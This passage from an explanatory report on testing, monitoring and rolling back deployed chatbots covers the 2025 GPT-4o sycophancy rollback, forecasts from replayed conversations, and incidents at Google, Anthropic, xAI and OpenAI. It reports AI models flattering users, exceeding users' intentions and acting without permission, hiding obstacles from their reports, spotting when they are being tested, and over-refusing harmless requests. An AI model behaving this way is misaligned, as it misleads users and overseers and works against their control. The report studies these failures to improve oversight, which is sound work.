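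OpenAI applied the method to about 120,000 tasks from its own staff. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks through GPT-5.4 gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast slightly more misbehaviour in several categories, nearly all of it minor. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. In later coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 exceeded users' intentions more often still, though at low rates. OpenAI has since simulated GPT-6 Astra's internal use. Williams and colleagues checked the simulation against real rates only for GPT-5.4, so there is no published result to compare with the GPT-5.5 forecast.

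### Forecasts by outsiders

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to older ChatGPT models if they agreed to share what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five OpenAI models and compared the results with real traffic.

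Forecasts based on WildChat were more accurate than its age would suggest. In the main study, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the real rate, although no earlier model had shown the behaviour. But Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as misstating tool results. Two-thirds of the conversations they replayed had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

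Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that Anthropic researchers had also assessed with a separate automated tool, the two rankings almost matched. GPT-5.4 may still favour OpenAI's models. Sheahan and Carroll got nearly the same order with another judge, but that was also an OpenAI model. Nobody has checked WildChat forecasts against another company's real traffic, and only the companies can do so. Some outsiders are getting closer to the companies' private evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models and monitoring from inside the company.

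### Rare failures, long conversations and new habits

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of a million, but the benefits agency, with 400,000 conversations a week, would see about two a year. Replaying more of the riskiest conversations and then adjusting the estimate for the extra ones could help if the team can guess which conversations are riskiest.

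A replay, like a shadow run, also can't show how users would respond to the new model's answers, so it can miss harms that build up over a conversation. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments. But their grader labelled only the last answer in both real and simulated conversations, so their check after launch could also miss gradual harms.

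The alternative is to simulate the user as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests its customer service chatbot on simulated customers who respond to each answer. Across four versions of the chatbot, scores from these conversations correlated closely with scores from real ones. Nubank then tried 29 configurations in over 16,000 simulated conversations and put the chosen model through a live A/B test. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points. Four versions are very few for a correlation. The share also includes customers who gave up, though satisfaction scores did not change significantly. Simulated customers' behavior also comes only from their designers and models, whereas a replay uses messages from real users.

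Neither method can predict how people will change their habits once they have the new model. If the agency's next chatbot can read photographs of official letters, residents will start sending eviction notices and asking what to do. None of the old conversations contains such a photograph, so the replay can't show how often the chatbot misreads a deadline. The agency would have to collect some letters and test the chatbot on them separately, then closely check how it handles the first real ones during the canary release.

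## Why did good test results miss ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The update had done well in offline tests, and the people who tried it in an A/B test liked it. The A/B test may have measured their approval correctly, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It had also trained the model partly on the same kind of approval that it then used to judge the update.

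### From launch to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Complaints began at once. The New York Times reported that a ChatGPT reply described a user's joke idea for a soggy cereal café as having "potential". More seriously, according to OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

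OpenAI monitored the update for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour wasn't good enough. Late that night it changed the system prompt, a quick fix that reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version first. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes a 29 April post in which Sam Altman said paid users were still waiting.

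The rollback removed the version that caused the outcry but left some of the sycophancy in place. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but The New York Times reported that this late-March update, known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman called "the last couple of" updates "sycophant-y". OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

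### What each check measured

OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for the April update, each trained slightly differently. They picked the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety and tested them on a small number of users, and one candidate, called HH, stood out.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
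| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | How the model feels to talk to | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the launch process had none | No result |

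Poor results on the safety tests could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process.

Sycophancy was already a known and measurable risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

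Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Employees told The New York Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users with over-the-top language. Three of them said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the team never recorded its concern as a formal test result. But if the employees are right, OpenAI staff had identified the specific problem before launch.

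OpenAI had to decide whether subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had tested well. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". It had also expected the change to be subtle, so it included little about it in the release notes.

### How approval became part of the training

OpenAI improves its chat models with reinforcement learning, which scores each answer using several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI suspects that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had limited sycophancy.

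A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward is

R = (1 − w) × r₁ + w × r₂,

where r₁ is the primary signal, r₂ is user feedback and w is the weight on user feedback. A user describes a hopeless business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. With w at 0.2, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. With w at 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. The switch comes when w passes 2/7, or about 0.29. User feedback can therefore be a useful signal at a low weight and start rewarding flattery at a higher one, even if nobody changes the primary signal.

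OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. The New York Times reported a simpler explanation from inside the company, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. OpenAI's postmortem doesn't compare the same update with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy.

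### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

The A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. Suppose a user's rating is the sum of an answer's usefulness and its flattery. If an update makes answers 2 points less useful but adds 3 points of flattery, the average rating rises by 1. Testing ten times as many users would measure that increase more precisely and make the result look even more convincing. Detecting a rare harm takes a larger sample, but sycophancy was common in the April update, so OpenAI needed a different measurement.

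In an experiment described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta researchers trained a model to predict which chatbot answers would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users attach to about 0.1% of messages. They used the prediction as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested versions that gave Love a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, Love reactions rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Helpfulness and safety scores fell at both 0.1 and 0.3, and helpfulness fell further at 0.3.

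A team that looked only at Love reactions would have chosen the version with the largest loss of helpfulness. When the researchers pushed training for Love reactions too far, the model learned to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted more of these reactions but didn't help users.

Return visits don't provide an independent check either. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more thumbs-up ratings on their first day were more likely to use Meta's chatbot the following week. OpenAI found that people preferred HH and came back to it more often, but these two encouraging results may therefore have largely measured the same thing.

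Timing makes this worse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the failure, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A resident who asks the benefits agency's chatbot about housing support will probably give a thumbs-up to "you qualify". She finds out weeks later whether it was true, but nobody asks her to rate the answer again.

The public backlash doesn't prove that most users disliked HH. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and the majority may have been content. That would be more worrying for a team that relies on user approval, because users might never have told it that anything was wrong.

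### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

Experiments since the rollback mostly support OpenAI's suspicion that users tend to approve of responses that agree with them, with one important exception. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that took one side or the other.

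People rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they were also 13% more willing to use the chatbot again, 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. But the comparison chatbot condemned the user, so some of the preference may be a dislike of criticism rather than a preference for flattery over a balanced answer.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with about a third if style had made no difference. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

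The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than those who used the neutral one did. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). That difference is small, and the researchers had chosen topics where uncritical validation could do harm. Still, an ordinary A/B test would have recorded the better ratings and missed the lower social satisfaction, which appeared only when someone asked about life outside the chat.

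*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, found severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in 0.076% of them, most often because the model validated what the user already thought. Users tended to rate conversations with this kind of potential more favourably than others.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the exception. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some had no chatbot, some had a standard one, and some had one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on the rating scale) and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that result was only marginally significant.

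These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the standard chatbot was already sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported what the user was inclined to do, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. People may like agreement only up to a point. They also have less reason to want comfort when deciding on investments than after a quarrel with a friend. Trust also depends on the form sycophancy takes. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) classes both obsequiousness and excitement as sycophancy, but found that people trusted chatbots less when they seemed obsequious and more when they seemed excited.

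Conlon and Schwardmann also found that the standard chatbot did some good. After talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together, so it mostly drew them away from their first inclination. The more sycophantic chatbot had no such effect. A team therefore can't infer from approval whether a model is sycophantic and has to measure sycophancy directly.

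### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's main promise was to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is imperfect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, improve its offline and A/B tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

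OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, contains the best evidence that the company followed through. OpenAI now had an offline sycophancy test, on which the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. It also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, a measurement the April test had lacked. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent in GPT-5's answers than in GPT-4o's among free users, and 75% less prevalent among paying users. In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests.

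These scores may become less reliable measures of sycophancy (Goodhart's law), because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* calls the reduction in sycophancy a large short-term improvement but raises the concern that such training would eventually teach models a subtler flattery that users don't notice.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its main promise. The system card reports the sycophancy results but gives no score that would have stopped the launch. It therefore shows that OpenAI ran the test, but not that OpenAI would have acted on a bad result.

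Commercial pressure also returned quickly. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such a goal gives a team the same reason to trust user approval as it had in April.

### When experts and metrics disagree

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers. The testers were right this time, but one case can't show how often they are right. OpenAI's postmortem gives no count of earlier updates that felt wrong to testers and turned out to be fine.

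Experts can also be confidently wrong about how a chatbot will affect its users. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of the standard chatbot, and 82.3% expected it to push people's choices further apart, but it brought them closer together. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's testers, who had used the model they were judging, while the researchers worked from a description. Still, the result suggests that a company should be wary of basing a launch decision solely on any expert's theory about users.

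Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault. Testers feel that something is off in 8 of those 10, and also in 27 of the 90 sound ones. If the company let testers veto any update that felt off, it would block 35 updates, including 27 harmless ones. It would release all 10 faulty updates if it ignored the testers. Vetoes also give power to the testers with the strongest tastes, so one who simply dislikes a warmer tone could block a version that helps people.

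I think an expert's objection should delay a launch but not decide whether it goes ahead. The testers would describe the problem with examples, and someone would then find a way to measure it. A complaint like "too eager to validate the user" is specific enough to measure. OpenAI could have taken 1,000 conversations in which a user proposes a bad plan, run them through the old and new versions, and counted how often each endorsed the plan. If the old version did so 20% of the time and the new one 30%, the 10-point difference would be about five times its standard error. This test needs no live users and could have been ready within days.

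Some of the testers' objections will be hard to measure, and then a named person has to decide and record the reason. Over several years, those records would show how often testers' doubts were justified, and therefore how much weight to give the next one. In April 2025, waiting would have meant keeping the old version for a few more days. OpenAI instead took the risk of releasing the update to a product that 500 million people used every week.

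## When do teams adjust, pause or roll back a model?

OpenAI responded to the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 first by changing the system prompt and then by rolling back the model. A team whose live system starts causing harm has at least four other options. This table lists all six, roughly from least to most disruptive:

| Response | Speed | How much harm it stops | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
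| Change the prompt | Minutes to hours | Usually only part | May change unrelated answers |
| Add a filter | Hours, or weeks if the team has to train one | Most of a harm that is easy to recognise | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Restrict a feature | Minutes to hours | All harm from that feature | Everyone loses its legitimate uses |
| Freeze the expansion | Immediate | None among current users, but no new users face it | Others wait longer for improvements |
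| Roll back | Minutes to days | All harm that the new version introduced | Brings back the old version's faults |
| Withdraw | Minutes to hours for a hosted model | All future harm from the system | Users lose the whole service |

These speeds depend on the team having the necessary tools and controlling the servers. Anthropic released a fix for its 2025 routing fault on 4 September. The fix reached Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September but was still being rolled out to Amazon's when the company published its postmortem.

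Teams can also pause work before launch. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra.

### What a slow response costs

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and an update raises its rate of harmful answers from 2 to 5 per 100,000. That adds 300 harmful answers a day, or 12.5 an hour. If the team orders a rollback that takes effect only after 24 hours, all 300 reach users. If it instead changes the prompt after one hour and removes 60% of the excess, the extra harm that day is

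12.5 + 23 × 12.5 × 0.4 = 127.5,

or about 128 harmful answers. The partial response does better because it comes sooner. But if the team stops there, another 120 extra harmful answers get through every day, and the total passes 300 after about two and a half days. The team should normally change the prompt at once and prepare the rollback while the new prompt limits the damage, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

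An hour after discovering the problem, the team can only guess that the new prompt will remove 60% of the excess. The prompt might instead raise the excess by half, which would mean 444 extra harmful answers that day. Changing the prompt still gives a lower expected total of harmful answers than waiting for the rollback, as long as the chance of that increase is below about 55%.

The new prompt could also cause needless refusals. If the chatbot refuses 1 harmless conversation in 10,000 because of it, about 960 people will be turned away in the remaining 23 hours. The prompt would prevent about 172 harmful answers in that time, so the change is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 5.6 times as bad as a needless refusal. That is probably true of advice that makes someone lose a benefit, but not of a slightly wrong recipe.

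Rolling back has a different cost. Suppose the update also repaired an old fault that caused 100 harmful answers a day, and a rollback would bring that fault back. Let P be the probability that the rise in harm is real, and let s be the seriousness of each new harm compared with an old one. Once the rollback has taken effect, it reduces total harm if

300 × s × P > 100.

| Seriousness of a new harm compared with an old one | Rolling back reduces harm if the probability of a real rise is above |
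|---|---|
| A quarter as serious | Never |
| Equally serious | 33% |
| 4 times as serious | 8% |
| 20 times as serious | 1.7% |

A team should therefore act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is more serious. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 conversations and find 5 harmful answers when they expected 2. If one update in ten causes a rise of this size and the others cause none, there is about a 35% chance that this rise is real. That barely justifies a rollback when the harms are equally serious, but easily justifies one when the new harms are four times as serious.

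Withdrawing the chatbot prevents the most harm, but users also lose the most. After the prompt change, the rate is 3.2 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, so a shutdown would block 31,250 conversations for every harmful answer it prevented. A company might accept that if the harmful answers were working instructions for a biological weapon, but probably not if they were wrong advice about a parking fine. If the team knows where the problem lies, restricting a feature blocks far fewer conversations. For example, if one feature accounts for 1% of conversations and all of the excess harmful answers, switching it off blocks about 333 conversations per harmful answer prevented.

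### Who may stop a model, and who may restart it

The team should agree on these weights before launch, because afterwards the people who built the update will have reasons to explain away a bad result. The team can then turn the weights into limits. Suppose an accurate grader reads 500,000 of the chatbot's conversations each day and finds an average of 10 harmful answers at the normal rate and 25 at the raised rate. A limit of 20 would give a false alarm a little more than once a year and catch the rise on the first day about 87% of the time.

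Teams can set lower limits for responses that cause little disruption. If the team freezes expansion at 16 harmful answers, chance alone will trigger a freeze on about one day in 20, but a false alarm only delays the rollout briefly. With this lower limit, the team would detect the real rise on the first day about 98% of the time.

Automatic triggers work best when software can measure the problem and people can easily reverse the response. A freeze is easy to reverse, and a rollback often is too, as long as the old version is still safe to use. A person should decide when the evidence consists of complaints or testers' impressions, or when the response would cut people off from something they depend on. The team also needs a rule for missing evidence, because otherwise a broken monitoring system could let a faulty version through. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* describes a decision rule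 that rejects a new model if the data needed to judge it don't arrive in time.

More people should have the authority to stop a rollout than to restart it. At the benefits agency, any engineer on duty could freeze an expansion or restore the previous prompt, while a named manager outside the product team would approve the relaunch. A mistaken freeze might deprive residents of a better service for a few hours, but a mistaken relaunch could expose all of them to the fault again. The agency should still review its false alarms, since staff who see too many will start ignoring alarms.

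Another organisation may hold some of the authority to adjust, pause or roll back a model. The agency licenses its model, so it can return to an earlier version only if the developer still offers it. Before each update, the agency should find out how long the old version will stay available and whether its own staff can switch back without the developer's help.

### When the old version is no refuge

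A rollback helps only if the old version still works. Drift may have made it less accurate since the team last used it, and they may have replaced it because of its faults.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tested a rule for choosing between three responses to drift in models that sort cases into categories:

- Retrain the model if a detector reports drift, at least 70% of the correct answers needed for training have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points.
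- Alert a person and keep the current model if there are signs of trouble but one of those conditions fails.
- Roll back if the retrained model fails a trial, first on 20% of cases and then on all of them. It fails if its accuracy is below the old model's by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always guessing the commonest category, or if the incoming data look corrupted.

The study scored each policy by

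U = correct predictions − ρ × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks),

where ρ is the cost of one retraining, measured in wrong predictions. It ran the policies on 13 streams of data, eight of them real and five with artificial changes added. The rivals included never retraining, retraining on a schedule, and retraining and fully deploying the new model after every drift alarm.

The results were unfavourable to rollback. When a retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, one of the two policies that retrained most freely had the best average score on every stream. On a stream of 581,012 forest records, a model that was never retrained scored about 41% of the maximum, retraining at every alarm scored 69%, and the three-response rule scored 64%. Many retrained models had failed the rule's trials even though they would have done better than the outdated one. Removing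 the trials, and with them the possibility of rolling back, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams.

Rollback did no better on the stream that the study designed to show its value, where subtle corruption spoiled the retraining data. The rule did roll back models there, but it scored about 25,800 points less than a policy of retraining at every alarm, over roughly 539,000 cases, and did worse in all 30 runs.

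The three-response rule did better when retraining carried a large penalty, measured in wrong predictions. On four streams, it beat never retraining, scheduled retraining and alarm-triggered retraining, but only when the penalty fell within a limited range. The lower end of that range varied by stream from 41 to 237 wrong predictions per retraining, and the study couldn't determine whether real penalties fall within these ranges. The rule also led to fewer unnecessary retrainings. On one stream with an artificial change, it retrained 60 times before the change across 30 runs, compared with 510 times for the alarm-triggered policy.

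These experiments don't justify abandoning canaries for chatbots. In the main experiments the correct answer arrived 800 cases later, but the benefits agency may never learn that it wrongly turned someone away. Every wrong prediction also counted equally, so the study gave no extra weight to avoiding a rare disaster. According to the study, the ranking of policies could change if some errors were worse than others.

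An old version has its own error rate, which may have risen since anyone last measured it. So before a rollback, the agency can replay the past day's conversations through the old version and have reviewers check the answers. The study also warns that automatic rollback in lending or healthcare could silently restore a model with known faults, and recommends keeping a person involved.

### Evidence for a relaunch

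After a rollback, the team has to decide how long to wait before trying again. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* compared a fixed wait of 5,000 cases with one that ended once the data had been clean for long enough. In all 30 runs on a stream with a burst of corrupted data followed by real drift, the drift began before the fixed wait had ended. Average accuracy was 62.5% with the fixed wait and 67.0% with the flexible one. But the researchers built this stream after their original test had found no difference, so the result shows that a fixed wait can reduce accuracy but not how often this happens.

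A pause should therefore end when the team has evidence that the fault is gone. The team needs a test that the faulty version fails, because passing a test that can't detect the fault doesn't show that the repair worked. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic developed more sensitive tests to distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also kept watching after it had acted. Its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it had measures in place against every known cause by 12 September but didn't close the incident until the 17th.

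The repaired version then needs another canary. In the invented example, the team wants to know whether the rate of harmful answers is back to 2 per 100,000 or still at 5. It could give the repaired version 1% of traffic for four days, have a grader check all 400,000 conversations, and approve the relaunch if the grader finds 12 or fewer harmful answers. A version whose repair worked would pass about 94% of the time, and one whose repair failed would pass about 4% of the time. A failed repair would lead to about 12 extra harmful answers during the canary, compared with 1,200 if everyone had received the new version for those four days.

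### Who noticed, and how long it took

The calculations so far start when the team notices the problem. In practice, noticing can take much longer than responding:

| Decision | Who noticed | Time before the main response | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Users | About 3 weeks after launch | Google switched off images of people | They returned after 6 months, for paying users first |
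| Claude quality faults, 2025 | Users | About 2 to 30 days per fault | Rollbacks and a routing fix | Anthropic planned constant tests of live systems |
| Claude Code faults, 2026 | Users | 4 to 34 days per change | Two reversals and a bug fix | Cancellations, and tighter control of prompts |
| Grok's image editing, 2026 | Users, victims and regulators | About 2 weeks for the first limit | A paywall, then limits on content | Official investigations, and continued failures |
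| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Before release | Cancellation | GPT-6.2 about 7 weeks later |
| GPT-6.2, 2026 | OpenAI | Before release | Release with extra instructions | Too recent to judge |

In February 2024, Google stopped its AI assistant, Gemini, from generating images of people but left the rest of the assistant running. Users had posted images it generated that showed Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Prabhakar Raghavan, then the Google executive responsible, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The pause lasted six months and blocked harmless portraits as well as inaccurate ones.

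Anthropic's 2025 faults show why teams can take weeks to respond to complaints. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. The company also failed to connect a surge of complaints on 29 August with a change it made that day to how it distributed traffic. Willison observed in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, but in this case the decline was real and lasted 56.5 hours for Opus 4.1.

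The routing fault also affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

One of the three faults came from an attempt to fix forward. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most likely next word. The following August, they wrote what they thought was a proper repair and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. They rolled the change back for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. They also rolled it back for a third, Sonnet 4, although they could not reproduce the bug there. That was a sensible precaution because keeping the change had little benefit and could have done a lot of harm.

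On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because longer reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to fix this without a rollback by making the setting more visible, but most people kept the default. It restored the high default on 7 April.

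By then, the idle-session bug had been making matters worse for almost two weeks. Anthropic later also withdrew the instruction to keep answers short and reset usage limits for all subscribers as compensation. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to use more gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable.

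Elon Musk's company xAI was slow to fix its chatbot Grok, and its first change restricted who could misuse the tool instead of preventing the misuse. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. On 9 January 2026, the company limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still make such images, and the British prime minister's office objected that the change turned unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop all users from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. In the following weeks, Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualised images of people, even when they told it that those people had not consented.

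Outsiders noticed the problem first in all four cases. In the invented example, acting quickly on the prompt saves 172 people from a harmful answer, but every day the fault goes unnoticed, another 300 people receive one. A team with a fixed budget would probably do more good by noticing problems a few days sooner than by rolling back a few hours faster. A complaints channel that groups reports by version and start date would have helped Anthropic in both years.

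### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October 2026, over safety problems its own staff found before any customer could use the model. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

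Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the decision as a delay, while Zeff reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of later models instead. The next model in the series was GPT-6.2, so Zeff's description was closer to what happened.

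This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a more capable model because of its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that a limit set in advance forced the decision, because Jain's phrase implies a limit but doesn't specify it. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Beaumont reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Waiting may also have been easier because OpenAI had released two other new models only a week earlier (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

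Seven weeks later, OpenAI released models with a related weakness. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they were more likely to leave out that something, such as a missing file, had prevented them from completing a task. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that made these omissions much less common.

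The two decisions are compatible if OpenAI considered unauthorised actions the more serious fault, or if GPT-6.1's dishonesty was worse or harder to correct. An agent that fails to mention an obstacle does less immediate damage than one that enters a system without permission, and a prompt change seems to have solved much of the problem. But the test results may be slightly too favourable, because GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

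The extra instructions protect people who use Codex, but a company that builds its own product on GPT-6.2 writes its own prompt and would have to add similar instructions. Suppose the benefits agency used the model to file claims. If a required document was missing, the chatbot might summarise its work without mentioning that it never submitted the claim, and the resident would wait for a payment that wasn't coming. To catch this, the agency would need to compare the chatbot's reports with its own record of submitted claims.

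### Losing a model that people depend on

Removing a model can also harm people. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Some users complained that this disrupted their work, and others wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned to their menus within a week. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, and promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

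On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said it was retiring the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, that is about 800,000 people. By then only paying subscribers could select GPT-4o, so its share among users who had the choice was higher than 0.1%.

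Bringing a model back because users demand it isn't always right. When Claude Code's users complained that it had become worse at their work, Anthropic could test the complaint. Many of GPT-4o's defenders missed its warmth, which is harder to separate from the faults OpenAI wanted to remove. GPT-4o was more sycophantic than GPT-5 in OpenAI's tests, and it often reinforced delusions in Transluce's simulations of people in crisis. It may therefore have been harming some of the people most attached to it. That is a reason to retire the model, but also to do it carefully, because a sudden loss could come at a bad moment for them.

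Nobody knows how much harm the withdrawals did. The protests show that some people were distressed, but not how many or for how long, and people who felt relieved or indifferent had little reason to post. OpenAI could have learned more by giving randomly chosen groups of GPT-4o's users different amounts of notice, such as two weeks or eight, and asking them about their wellbeing before and after. When a model is doing serious damage, a team can't wait eight weeks, but it can still tell users on the day what has changed and why, let them save their conversations, and direct anyone who is struggling to a person who can help.

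## What must be measured when the system acts on its own?

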